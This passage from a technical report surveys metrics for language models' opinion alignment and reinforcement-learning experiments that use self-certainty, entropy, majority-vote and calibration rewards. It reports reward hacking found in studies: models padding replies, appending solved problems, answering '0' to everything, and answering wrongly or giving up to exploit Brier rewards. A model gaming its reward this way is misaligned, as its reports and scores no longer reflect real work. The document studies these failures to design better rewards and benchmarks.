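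Recent models generally do not fit this description, although they can fail in other ways. In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) tested models on 59 four-option economics questions from a US Pew Research Center survey. They compared *base models*, which have only learned to continue text, with *post-trained* versions of them, which developers have trained further to act as assistants. In one format, the model repeatedly played a survey participant and answered in its own words, and a second model sorted the replies into the four options. In the other, the model saw the options and estimated the percentage of the population that would choose each one.

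The table shows average errors over seven conditions, the whole sample and six demographic groups. Lower is better.

| Model | Sampled replies, total variation | Sampled replies, Wasserstein | Stated percentages, total variation | Stated percentages, Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, base | 0.263 | 0.457 | 0.236 | 0.492 |
| Qwen3-14B, post-trained | 0.458 | 0.703 | 0.213 | 0.422 |
| Olmo-3 32B, base | 0.274 | 0.443 | 0.223 | 0.460 |
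| Olmo-3.1 32B, post-trained | 0.427 | 0.643 | 0.185 | 0.347 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | – | 0.142 | 0.267 |
| Uniform answers | 0.271 | 0.582 | 0.271 | 0.582 |

Claude Opus 4.6 had about half the error of uniform answers on both measures. The base models also reproduced some of the differences between demographic groups, which a model with uniform answers cannot do. Across the 15 pairs of groups, the distances between a base model's simulated groups had a rank correlation of 0.61 to 0.75 with the distances between the real groups.

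The sampled replies of post-trained models were so repetitive that the models in the table did worse on both measures than evenly spread answers would have, even though the researchers had raised the randomness of the sampling. These models also roughly doubled the differences between groups, while base models shrank them to about 70% of their true size.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' warning therefore no longer describes how models answer in general, but their baseline is still necessary. Dividing the Wasserstein distances in the table by 3 and subtracting the result from 1 gives opinion alignment scores. Uniform answers score 0.81, the post-trained Qwen model's sampled replies score 0.77, and Claude Opus 4.6's stated percentages score 0.91. A reader who saw only the 0.77 might take it for fairly good alignment, even though it is lower than the score for uniform answers.

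### Rankings that change with the method

In Grief-Albert and colleagues' study, whether the base or post-trained model did better depended on the response format. With sampled replies, every base model beat its post-trained version in every condition. With stated percentages, the post-trained version did better in the two larger pairs, while in the 7-billion-parameter pair the differences were tiny and the order depended on the metric. These results favor base models for a social scientist who wants realistic interview replies, and the two larger post-trained models for one who wants a forecast of the percentages.

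Grief-Albert and colleagues suggest that a post-trained model plays an assistant who is playing a survey participant, which narrows the range of its replies. They acknowledge the simpler possibility that post-training just makes outputs less varied. Their evidence comes from a single 2019 survey, and researchers outside the companies that make the leading commercial models cannot run the comparison on them because the base versions are not public.

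Whether a model beats guessing can depend on the metric. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo base model did slightly worse than uniform answers by total variation (0.274 against 0.271) but clearly better by Wasserstein distance (0.443 against 0.582). Across all base models and conditions, sampled replies beat uniform answers in 20 of 21 comparisons by Wasserstein distance but in only 11 of 21 by total variation. The base models often chose an option next to the right one, which Wasserstein distance treats as a smaller error than a more distant option, while total variation treats both errors the same.

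Alignment also depends on the language of the questions. Liu and colleagues asked each model to state percentages, first in English and then in the language of each country's questionnaire. Switching from English to Chinese prompts raised DeepSeek-V3's alignment with China from 0.795 to 0.847 and moved it from seventh to fourth of eight models. Llama 3 fell from third to sixth, although its score rose slightly. Across ten countries and several ways of prompting, the local language improved alignment in over 82% of 240 cases. Durmus and colleagues had earlier found no such benefit from translation, but they used the next-token probabilities of a single model, so the answer format may explain some of the difference.

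A country's position can also depend on the baseline. DeepSeek-R1 had high scores for the United States (0.897) and Chile (0.895) and low ones for Egypt (0.786) and Myanmar (0.788). Liu and colleagues also calculated how well the average of all countries' answers matched each country. Against this baseline, DeepSeek-R1 represented the United States about as well as expected but Chile less well than expected, because the worldwide average was closer to Chilean opinion than the model was.

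A single score per country, averaged over topics, can also hide a model's poor match with public opinion on one topic. *Mind the Gap* (Shankar, S P and colleagues, 2026) compared models, prompted in English and in local languages, with surveys from 12 Asian countries and territories. It reports that the models generally matched public opinion on broad social issues but consistently misrepresented religious views, especially those of minorities. Local-language prompts only partly closed these gaps.

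Some evidence suggests that rankings are more stable. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) studied seven *reward models*, which score replies so that developers can train language models to produce better ones. It converted their scores for survey answers into probabilities and compared these with the answers of 60 US demographic groups. The resulting rankings of the groups were similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The correlation was high for income groups (0.91) and political parties (0.83) but near zero for citizenship (0.05).

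However, the level of alignment depended mainly on the model. In a second dataset, of people's conversations with chatbots, alignment with all participants together ranged from 0.732 to 0.930. Some of this range may come from converting rewards to probabilities, because the result depends on the scale of the rewards. Two answers with rewards of 1 and 0 get probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27, but rewards of 10 and 0 give the first answer nearly all the probability. Models with small differences in reward will therefore have probabilities close to uniform. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' explanation might then apply to the consistent order of the groups, if some groups' answers are closer to uniform than others. Elle's statistical test rules out chance as the cause of the order, but it doesn't distinguish a shared social bias from this alternative.

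### Reporting mean and spread separately

Wang and colleagues found another reversal in their study of model judges. The better of two methods for predicting how human opinion would divide between two replies depended on the distance measure used. One method used GPT-4o's full distribution, and the other put all the probability on that distribution's mean. When GPT-4o scored each reply separately and without written reasoning, the full distribution had the smaller error by ordinary Wasserstein distance (0.222 against 0.247), but the mean had the smaller error by Wasserstein-2 distance (0.349 against 0.386).

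The Wasserstein-2 distance squares the number of steps each answer moves, averages the squares and takes the square root. Squaring gives large misses more weight, which favours a prediction in the middle. In the five-point example, the two models no longer tie, because the distance is 2 for the one that always answers 3 and 2.83 for the one that always answers 1.

Its square also splits into three parts:

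W₂² = (difference in means)² + (difference in standard deviations)² + remaining difference in shape

This suggests reporting the first two parts side by side instead of one score. If people split evenly between 1 and 5, their answers have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2.

| Model's answers | Opinion alignment score | Mean minus people's mean | Spread minus people's spread |
|---|---|---|---|
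| Always 3 | 0.5 | 0 | −2 |
| Always 1 | 0.5 | −2 | −2 |
| Random | 0.8 | 0 | −0.59 |

The table now separates the two models that scored 0.5. Always answering 3 gets the average right but misses all the disagreement, while always answering 1 gets both wrong. The signs matter because a model's spread can be too narrow or too wide. In *Speak vs. Know*, next-token distributions were much narrower than the public's, and stated percentages were somewhat wider. Both errors simply lower an alignment score, although a researcher could correct for them in opposite ways. When averaging over questions, it is safer to report the typical size of the mismatch as well as its direction, because a model that is too conservative on half the questions and too liberal on the other half could otherwise show an average mismatch of zero.

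The mean and standard deviation together still don't show the shape of the distribution. If a quarter of people answer 1, half answer 3 and a quarter answer 5, the mean and standard deviation are the same as for answers picked uniformly at random from 1 to 5, although nobody chose 2 or 4. Both figures also require ordered options that are roughly evenly spaced. Answers to a question such as which party someone voted for have no mean, so the researcher has to report the percentage who chose each option.

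## Training experiments that use the score as a reward

The tests described so far used models that weren't trained to raise the scores being tested. If a confidence score has a high AUROC in such a test, then among the answers the model already gives, the more confident ones are more often right. This doesn't show that training the model to be more confident would make it right more often, because training changes the answers.

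Researchers can use reinforcement learning to test directly whether a confidence score still tracks accuracy when a model is trained to increase that score. A program samples several of the model's replies to a question, assigns each a number called the *reward*, and adjusts the model's weights to make replies with higher rewards more likely. If the reward is a confidence score and training doesn't use the correct answers, researchers can use those answers to measure accuracy separately from confidence. Goodhart's law predicts that confidence will become a less reliable guide to accuracy.

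Most of the people who ran these experiments had the more practical aim of training models without answer keys or test programs. Standard training for mathematics and programming rewards correct answers, so someone has to supply the answers or write programs that test them. A *certainty reward* requires only questions, because it is computed from the model's own confidence or self-agreement.

### Four forms of Goodhart's law

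David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divided Goodhart's law into four mechanisms, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises.

- *Regressional*: the measure correlates imperfectly with the goal, so picking the highest values partly picks whatever else raises the measure.
- *Extremal*: strong optimisation leads to cases unlike the ones in which people observed the correlation, and the relationship is different there.
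- *Causal*: the measure and the goal go together without the measure producing the goal, so raising the measure may not help.
- *Adversarial*: someone with other aims manipulates the measure.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates the regressional form with a basketball team that drafts players on height alone. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) illustrates the causal form with answer length. Informative answers tend to be long, but padding an answer doesn't make it more informative.

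The mechanisms would produce different results. If confidence were only an imperfect guide to correctness, using it as the reward should usually still raise accuracy, but more slowly than confidence. If accuracy falls while confidence keeps rising, this suggests that the model has moved to replies for which the earlier relationship between confidence and correctness no longer holds.

### Rewards computed from the model's own outputs

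Most certainty rewards reuse scores from earlier in this report. In the table, T is the number of tokens in the reply, yₜ is the token at step t, pₜ is the next-token distribution at that step, and U is the uniform distribution over the vocabulary.

| Reward | Formula |
|---|---|
| Negative token entropy | −(1/T) · Σₜ H(pₜ) |
| Average token log-probability | (1/T) · Σₜ log pₜ(yₜ) |
| Sequence probability | p₁(y₁) · p₂(y₂) · … · p_T(y_T) |
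| Self-certainty | (1/T) · Σₜ KL(U ‖ pₜ) |
| Majority vote | 1 if the reply's final answer is the most common among N samples, 0 otherwise |

*Self-certainty* is the only new one. It is the average Kullback-Leibler divergence from the uniform distribution to the model's, and for a vocabulary of V tokens:

KL(U ‖ p) = −(1/V) · Σᵥ log [V · p(v)]

Every token has equal weight in this sum, so the result depends heavily on how close to zero the probabilities of the unlikely tokens are. With a vocabulary of four tokens, the distribution (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) has an entropy of 0.17 nats and a self-certainty of 2.1. The distribution (0.5, 0.4998, 0.0001, 0.0001) has an entropy of 0.70 nats but a self-certainty of 3.6. Self-certainty is therefore higher for the near-tie between two tokens than for the clear favourite, because the near-tie gives the other tokens much lower probabilities.

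### The gains reported in 2025

Two papers from May 2025 argued for using certainty as a reward. In *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025) used negative token entropy as the reward, in a method they call RENT. They trained six models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families. They did not use the answers in training, and they trained and tested on the same questions for every dataset except GSM8K, a school mathematics set.

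They also trained one of the models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with several other rewards. The figures are accuracies on three sets of competition mathematics problems (MATH500, AMC and AIME) and one set of graduate-level science questions (GPQA).

| Reward | GSM8K | MATH500 | AMC | AIME | GPQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.906 | 0.762 | 0.423 | 0.110 | 0.311 | 0.502 |
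| Correct format only | 0.913 | 0.774 | 0.458 | 0.156 | 0.338 | 0.528 |
| Random (0 or 1) | 0.910 | 0.774 | 0.459 | 0.156 | 0.342 | 0.528 |
| Majority vote | 0.933 | 0.822 | 0.521 | 0.172 | 0.346 | 0.559 |
| Self-certainty | 0.929 | 0.783 | 0.525 | 0.200 | 0.337 | 0.555 |
| Negative token entropy | 0.911 | 0.823 | 0.518 | 0.270 | 0.365 | 0.577 |

A random reward produced about a third of RENT's average gain. So did the format reward, which is given when the model puts its answer where the grading program checks for it. The rest of the gain is harder to dismiss, because RENT beat the format reward in 25 of 30 comparisons across six models and five benchmarks. However, its lead over majority vote comes entirely from AIME, which has only 30 problems.

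Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, trained models on 7,500 mathematics problems with self-certainty as the reward, a method they call Intuitor. With the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, this raised accuracy on MATH500 from 0.544 to 0.612, while training on correct answers raised it to 0.636. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems not used in training, Intuitor raised accuracy from 0.093 to 0.153, while training on correct mathematical answers lowered it to 0.085.

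The 1.5-billion-parameter model improved far more on GSM8K, from 0.002 to 0.711. Before training, it answered chat-style prompts with repetitive nonsense, so learning to reply in a usable form probably accounts for much of the gain.

Zhao and colleagues also looked for signs that training was exploiting the reward. When an unchanging copy of the original model calculated self-certainty, the trained model began, after about 100 updates, to answer the question and then append another problem that it had already solved, which raised the average self-certainty. Replies became much longer and accuracy collapsed. Trial and error is enough to explain this behavior, although it resembles adversarial manipulation. Some replies happened to include an extra solved problem, they received higher rewards, and training made them more common.

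When the model being trained calculated its own self-certainty, the trick did not appear. Self-certainty also separated right answers from wrong ones better after this training than after training on correct answers. Zhao and colleagues concluded that letting the score change with the model prevents exploitation, but longer experiments did not support this.

### Sharpening

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, explain both the gains and their limits by a process called *sharpening*, in which training concentrates probability on answers the model already prefers. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the standard training on correct answers.)

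Suppose a model gives one answer to a question 60% of the time. Training rewards that answer with 1 and every other answer with 0, and subtracts a penalty for moving away from a reference copy of the model. The penalty is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the reference multiplied by a weight, β. The distribution that does best under this objective multiplies each reply's old probability by e^(reward/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. The probability p of the majority answer therefore becomes:

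p_new = p · e^(1/β) / (p · e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

With β = 1, this is 0.6 × 2.718 / (0.6 × 2.718 + 0.4) = 0.80. If the updated model becomes the reference, the next round gives 0.92 and the one after that 0.97. Each round multiplies the odds of the majority answer by 2.718.

The formula does not depend on whether the majority answer is correct. If it is correct, the model's accuracy on the question rises from 60% to 80% to 92%. If it is wrong, accuracy can fall from 30% to 15% to 6%. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) similarly reports that rewarding the majority answer drives the probability of the model's most likely answer to 1, even when that answer is wrong.

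Sharpening can still raise average accuracy. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time on each of two questions. On a third, it is right 30% of the time and gives the same wrong answer the other 70% of the time. Its average accuracy is 50%. After complete sharpening, it is always right on the first two questions and always wrong on the third, for an average of 67%. The original model would have reached the same accuracy by taking a majority vote over many sampled replies, so training removes the need for the vote but doesn't teach the model a new answer.

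Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, based their method on this advantage of voting. They recalculate the majority answers as the model changes, and expect the reward to be useful as long as a vote is more accurate than a single reply. But sharpening gradually removes the advantage, because a vote among identical replies is no more accurate than any one of them.

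He et al. state a theorem that the majority answer's probability converges to 1 if the majority answer never changes and its probability rises in every round. The second assumption is too weak to guarantee convergence in real training, where each round moves only part of the way to the best distribution. For example, a probability that starts at 0.6 and rises by 0.1, then 0.05, then 0.025 and so on increases every round but never passes 0.8. The result does hold if each round reaches the best distribution.

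A bigger gap is that the theorem does not fully account for the collapse it is supposed to explain. If the majority answers never change, neither does the accuracy of the vote, and the accuracy of single replies would level off when it reaches the same value, as in the example with three questions. For accuracy to fall towards zero, training must also replace correct majority answers with wrong ones.

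### Rise and fall

In their main experiment, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems and tested it on three competition sets. At first, rewarding the majority vote worked at least as well as rewarding correct answers. Later, the model's accuracy fell while agreement among its replies kept rising.

The researchers then varied the sampling temperature, batch size, penalty weight and number of sampled replies for five certainty rewards. Nearly all settings eventually made the model worse, although some delayed the decline. With the most stable combination they found, the model collapsed after about 1,000 updates, or four passes through the problems.

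*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) shows how correct majority answers can disappear. After 846 updates on science questions with a majority-vote reward, Qwen2.5-3B was answering "0" to unrelated problems. Asked how to prepare a sugar solution, the model calculated the correct mass, 68.4 grams, in its reasoning but gave 0 as the final answer. Asked for the maximum speed of a wheel, it wrote the correct formula in its reasoning but again answered 0. Both replies earned the full reward because all the samples for each problem gave the same final answer.

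A model that always answers 0 is guaranteed to agree with itself on every question, including those on which it used to agree on the right answer. Analysing one question at a time misses this outcome because the same weights produce the answers to all the questions. The final answer is also no longer connected to the reasoning, so agreement between answers is no longer evidence that several lines of reasoning reached the same conclusion.

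Training collapsed much sooner in some models than in others. With a majority-vote reward, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B collapsed within 40 updates and Qwen2.5-1.5B within 200. A version of the Qwen model already trained on another model's reasoning stayed stable throughout.

He and colleagues propose using the time to collapse to predict how much a model would gain from standard training on correct answers. Among seven models, those that lasted longer gained more. However, three collapsed within 22 updates and the other four lasted at least 112, so the correlation may largely reflect a difference between two groups. He and colleagues also say the method needs no correct answers, which is true of the training. But detecting collapse does require them, because the paper defines collapse as the point where fewer than 1% of rewards match those that correct answers would give.

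### How each reward fails

He and colleagues found a different pattern of failure for each type of reward.

Training with *sequence probability* as the reward led to very short replies, because each extra token multiplies the reward by a number below 1.

Using *negative token entropy* or *average token log-probability* as the reward led to repetition. Both are averages over tokens, so a model can raise its reward without improving its solution by adding tokens that are easy to predict. For example, if a 100-token reply has an average entropy of 0.5 nats, repeating a phrase for another 100 tokens at 0.01 nats each lowers the average to about 0.26 nats.

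*Self-certainty* and *majority vote* declined more slowly and did not collapse within one pass through the problems. The researchers suggest that self-certainty puts less direct pressure on the most likely token, and that voting depends only on the final answer, so it does not reward shortening or padding. Voting can still be exploited in another way, as the answers of "0" show.

The researchers also trained the model on single problems, using average token log-probability as the reward. Training changed the model's most likely reply from wrong to right on two of the 25 problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, it made the model more confident in its existing answer, whether right or wrong.

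### Certainty rewards for programming

Majority voting is hard to use for code because two correct programs may look completely different. Jin, Zhao and colleagues therefore tested four rewards based on token probabilities in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026). They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model, which could already write long chains of reasoning, on 6,753 programming problems. Two of the researchers, Xuandong Zhao and Dawn Song, had also worked on Intuitor.

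Training with rewards from test cases raised accuracy on LiveCodeBench to 15.4% after 100 updates. With negative token entropy as the reward, accuracy reached 16.6% after 30 updates but then fell. Accuracy declined the most with self-certainty, to 9.3% after 200 updates, although self-certainty was one of the slower rewards to fail in mathematics.

| After 100 updates | Test-case reward | Certainty rewards |
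|---|---|---|
| Average reply length, in tokens | about 5,300 | 731 to 1,049 |
| Self-certainty (23.8 at the start) | 24.5 | 30.6 to 36.2 |
| Density of reasoning words (12.5 at the start) | 11.4 | 4.2 to 5.3 |
| Share of repeated text (0.001 at the start) | 0.002 | 0.017 to 0.030 |

He and colleagues had suggested that averaging over tokens would probably reduce the bias towards short replies. All four of these rewards are averages, but replies still shrank under each one, from an average of about 7,300 tokens early in training. A likely reason is that tokens in the middle of a long argument, where the model weighs alternatives, are less predictable than the rest. Leaving them out raises the average reward per token as well as shortening the reply.

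Jin and colleagues also repeated the check on which Intuitor had done well and got the opposite result. After 105 updates with self-certainty as the reward, self-certainty had risen for both correct and incorrect programs, and it distinguished them less well than in the model trained on test cases. The two studies differ in task, model and training settings, so comparing them does not show why the results differ. Still, a developer can't assume that a certainty score still detects errors after training has raised it.

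Training on certainty rewards first and switching to test cases later might save money. A model that switched after 50 updates with self-certainty reached 15.1%, about the same as training on test cases from the start, but switching after 105 updates gave only 12.0%. The paper says that such damage is hard to reverse for all four rewards, but its figures show less damage for two of them. With token entropy, for example, the model reached 15.1% after an early switch and 14.8% after a late one.

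### Small datasets and test-time training

He and colleagues trained a model on sets of between 32 and 16,384 problems, always for 600 updates with a majority-vote reward. The model remained stable with 32 or 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more. The results for 32 and 512 problems held in three repetitions with different random samples.

Their explanation is that a model can memorise answers to a few problems without changing its general behaviour. In support, they found that the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the original model was 0.057 after 600 updates on 32 problems, and roughly double that on 512. This fits the explanation but doesn't show that the smaller change prevented collapse.

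Small sets suit *test-time training*, in which a developer trains a model on the questions it has to answer. When trained on 40 competition problems, the model improved on them and on a separate set, and did not collapse. In programming, however, Jin and colleagues trained on the 279 problems of a LiveCodeBench release, and accuracy with self-certainty as the reward still fell from 16% to 10%, although more slowly than in the main experiment. Since 279 is between the set sizes that were safe and unsafe in mathematics, the difference could come from either the number of problems or the task.

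He and colleagues then chose 32 problems on which the model's majority answer was almost always wrong. Training made the model give the same wrong answers to them more consistently, but its accuracy on two other problem sets rose. Rewards for correct answers can't explain the rise, because there were none after 100 updates. The model may have learned something general, such as finishing its solutions in the right format, or sharpening may have spread to questions on which its majority answer was right. The gain from random rewards in the RENT experiments is similarly puzzling.

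The conditions under which training without labels works are still unsettled, according to *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (October 2026), which tries to explain why majority-vote rewards can track rewards for correct answers.

Xing, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding the Journey, Not Just the Destination*, try to make the vote more reliable by giving more weight to replies in which the gap between the two most likely tokens stays steady. They also reduce the reward if the steadiest reply disagrees with the winning answer. This may catch weak majorities, but it offers no protection against a mistake that the model makes steadily every time, because all the evidence comes from that model's own probabilities.

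### A correction for writing tasks

A certainty reward would be especially convenient for creative writing, which has no correct answer to reward, but it is also especially risky because the most predictable text is rarely the best. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) found in *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* that rewarding log-probability improved writing scores but pushed models towards stock phrases, a problem they call *triviality bias*.

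Their correction compares two versions of a model, one from before and one from after training on good writing. If these give a token probabilities b and s, the reward for the token is:

log s + k · (1 − s)^λ · log(s/b)

The last factor is large for tokens that training on good writing made more likely. The middle factor shrinks this bonus for tokens that are already highly predictable. Both k and λ are adjustable settings.

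With both settings at 1, a stock word with a probability of 0.95 in both versions gets a reward of −0.05. A more distinctive word whose probability rose from 0.1 to 0.5 gets −0.69 + 0.5 × 1.61 = 0.11. Log-probability alone would have given the stock word the higher reward, −0.05 against −0.69.

A model based on Qwen2.5-7B scored 63.1 for literature and arts on one writing benchmark before reinforcement learning, 64.6 after training with the uncorrected reward, and 67.8 with the corrected one. Another model's score fell from 70.6 to 69.6 with the uncorrected reward but rose to 74.2 with the corrected one. Gains in some other categories were negligible, and language models did all the grading.

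The corrected reward favours different words but still pushes the model towards a single choice. Wang and colleagues show that, at any one step, the plain reward is highest for a model that always picks the same token. Their argument relies only on the expected reward being a weighted average of the rewards for individual tokens. This is also true of the corrected reward, so the best policy is again to pick one token every time. They report that entropy fell more gently with the correction, which is consistent with a weaker version of the same tendency. Training also used a high-quality reference text for each prompt, so the method still depends on good examples.

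### Rewards for stated confidence

When correct answers are available, a developer can train a model to state a confidence along with its answer and reward it for being calibrated. If the reward is a proper scoring rule, the model does best, for a given answer, by reporting its confidence honestly. But the model also chooses the answer, so it can score well by giving one that is clearly wrong and reporting a confidence near zero.

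Suppose the model states a confidence c, and the reward is −(1 − c)² if the answer is right and −c² if it is wrong. For a real attempt that is right with probability p, the best report is c = p, and the expected reward is:

−p(1 − p)² − (1 − p)p² = −p(1 − p)

At p = 0.6, the expected reward is −0.24. If the model gives an answer that is certainly wrong and states a confidence of 0, the reward is 0, the highest possible. A pure Brier reward therefore gives the model an incentive to answer wrongly on every question it is unsure of.

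In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) solve this by adding 1 to the reward for a correct answer. An honest attempt with probability p of being right then has an expected reward of p − p(1 − p) = p², while an answer sure to be wrong, given with confidence 0, still gets 0. An honest attempt therefore earns more on average whenever the model has any chance of being right, and the expected reward rises with that chance. The researchers report that this method, called RLCR, substantially improved calibration and kept accuracy high, both on the kinds of questions used in training and on others. Ordinary training on correctness made calibration worse.

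The size of the calibration term matters a lot. Here are the expected rewards for an honest attempt under four schemes, each of which gives 0 for an answer that is sure to be wrong and is given with confidence 0.

| Chance of being right | Brier alone | Correctness minus Brier | Correctness minus twice Brier | Correctness minus log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.16 | 0.04 | −0.12 | −0.30 |
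| 0.4 | −0.24 | 0.16 | −0.08 | −0.27 |
| 0.6 | −0.24 | 0.36 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| 0.8 | −0.16 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.30 |

Doubling the Brier term in RLCR's reward gives an answer the model knows is wrong a higher expected reward than one with a chance of being right below 0.5. It is easy to double the term by accident because Brier loss has two definitions. The version for several labels sums the squared differences over all outcomes, so with two outcomes it is twice the single squared difference that RLCR uses. If log loss in natural logarithms replaces the Brier term, the threshold is about 0.65.

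### Confidence reward hacking

In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) use the term *confidence reward hacking* for cases where a model gains reward by answering wrongly. They set out three conditions that a reward must meet to be *non-hackable*, meaning that it prevents this behavior.

1. Higher confidence increases the reward for a right answer and decreases it for a wrong one.
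2. For any chance of being right, stating that chance gives the highest expected reward.
3. The expected reward for an honest report increases with the chance of being right.

Proper scoring supplies the second condition but not the third, which the pure Brier reward breaks for every chance below 0.5.

They also show that such rewards are equivalent to a collection of bets plus a fixed bonus for being right. In RLCR, there is a bet for every threshold t between 0 and 1, which adds 2(1 − t) to the reward for a right answer and subtracts 2t for a wrong one. The model takes every bet whose threshold is below its stated confidence. Each bet has an expected value of 2(p − t), so the model should take only the bets with t below p, which it does by stating p. Integrating the expected values from 0 to p gives p², as before. Answering wrongly on purpose never helps, because the model can always decline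 a bad bet by stating a lower confidence.

Tan and colleagues tested these predictions mainly on Qwen2.5-3B. The table shows the model's accuracy after training on two of their datasets. HotpotQA-Modified contains questions about sets of passages, with two passages removed at random to make some questions much harder. DeepMath is a collection of difficult mathematics problems.

| Reward | HotpotQA-Modified, easy | HotpotQA-Modified, medium | HotpotQA-Modified, hard | DeepMath, easy |
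|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.627 | 0.425 | 0.210 | 0.531 |
| Brier alone | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Correctness minus Brier | 0.632 | 0.418 | 0.203 | 0.511 |
| Correctness minus twice Brier | 0.530 | 0.232 | 0.096 | 0.000 |
| Correctness minus log loss | 0.202 | 0.062 | 0.020 | 0.000 |

With the doubled Brier term, accuracy on HotpotQA-Modified was 16% lower on easy questions and 54% lower on hard ones than with training on correctness alone. The model had largely stopped attempting questions when an attempt would not raise its expected reward. By the end of training, it sometimes replied "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. Damani and colleagues had also tried hackable rewards but, according to Tan and colleagues, found no clear evidence of hacking on practical datasets.

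The incentive on each question does not fully explain the results. On DeepMath, the model gave up even on easy problems, some of which it could presumably have solved more than half the time. On BigMath, another mathematics set, the doubled Brier term left accuracy on hard problems almost unchanged (0.319 against 0.323), although giving up on many of them would have increased the reward. One possible reason is that the model cannot predict which questions it will get right. It would then learn whichever single habit brings more reward across the whole dataset, which is attempting every question when most are easy and giving up when most are hard.

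A non-hackable reward can also lead to poor accuracy. One such reward, which behaves like log loss at high confidence, reduced accuracy on easy DeepMath problems to 0.331. Because this reward gives the model no incentive to answer wrongly, it must have made learning harder in some other way.

Non-hackable rewards also differ in how they treat mistakes in the stated confidence. Under RLCR, stating c when the true chance is p lowers the expected reward by (c − p)², so overstating by 0.2 is penalized as much as understating by 0.2. Other rewards penalize one error more than the other, and models trained on them generally shifted away from the more heavily penalized error. Training on correctness alone produced the most overconfident models, since stated confidence has no effect on that reward.

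All these rewards depend on the grader's accuracy. If a grading program wrongly rejects one in ten correct answers because of their format, the confidence that maximizes expected reward for a certainly correct answer is 0.9. The model then learns to predict whether the grader will accept an answer rather than whether it is correct.

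## What published evaluations report as one figure

A benchmark score can influence a model even if nobody uses it as a training reward. Developers compare versions of a model by score, keep the higher-scoring one and publish its result.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that most benchmarks favour models that guess. If a right answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, guessing scores higher on average than abstaining whenever the guess has any chance of being right. A model that guesses the birthdays of 3,650 strangers will get about 10 right and 3,640 wrong, and it will outrank an otherwise identical model that answers "I don't know" each time.

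Researchers from OpenAI and Georgia Tech checked ten popular benchmarks. Nine gave no credit for abstaining, including SWE-bench, which tests software repairs, and the science test GPQA. In the tenth, WildBench, a language model rates replies from 1 to 10, and under its rubric "I don't know" may score lower than a fair reply that contains invented facts.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost all of them and got more than three quarters wrong. Its accuracy was still slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often abstained.

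### A penalty for wrong answers

The proposed repair is to subtract t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer, where t is the confidence above which the model should answer. The expected score from answering is then:

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

The expected score from answering is positive only if p is greater than t. The penalty for an error is 1 point at t = 0.5, 3 points at t = 0.75 and 9 points at t = 0.9. The 2025 paper lists 2 points for t = 0.75, but its formula gives 3, as does the 2026 version. With a penalty of 3, the expected score from answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points at 80% confidence and −0.2 points at 70%. Awarding t points for abstaining and none for errors creates the same incentive.

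Kalai and colleagues also recommend stating the penalty in the instructions. Without this information, a model has to use one confidence threshold for answering, which will be too high for some uses and too low for others. With it, the same model can adjust its threshold to each case.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* reports results for four models on SimpleQA, with and without a simple check against errors. In the check, the model answers twice, judges whether its two answers are consistent, and abstains if they are not. The table uses the results for questions that did not mention the scoring. The share of wrong answers is the score with no penalty minus the score with a penalty of 1.

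| Model | Right, without check | Wrong, without check | Right, with check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check lowers every model's accuracy, so a developer who cares about that headline figure would reject it. A small penalty for wrong answers is enough to reverse that decision. Gemini 3 Pro lost 10 points of right answers and avoided 19 points of wrong ones, so the check raises its score at any penalty above about 0.5 per wrong answer. The threshold is lower for the other three models.

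Without the check, stating a penalty of 1 in the question raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18, but Gemini 3 Pro's only from 0.43 to 0.46. The paper also reports that, once the question states the scoring, the check helps at every penalty, including zero. At zero, though, the instructions tell the model never to abstain, so the researchers replaced the check with a prompt that selects the better of two answers, and scores rose by only 0.01 or 0.02.

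At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so a program that always printed "I don't know" would have scored higher. The questions stated the penalty, so the models either overestimated their chances of being right or failed to act on the rule; they were not simply guessing because the test rewarded it.

### Benchmarks that have adopted penalties

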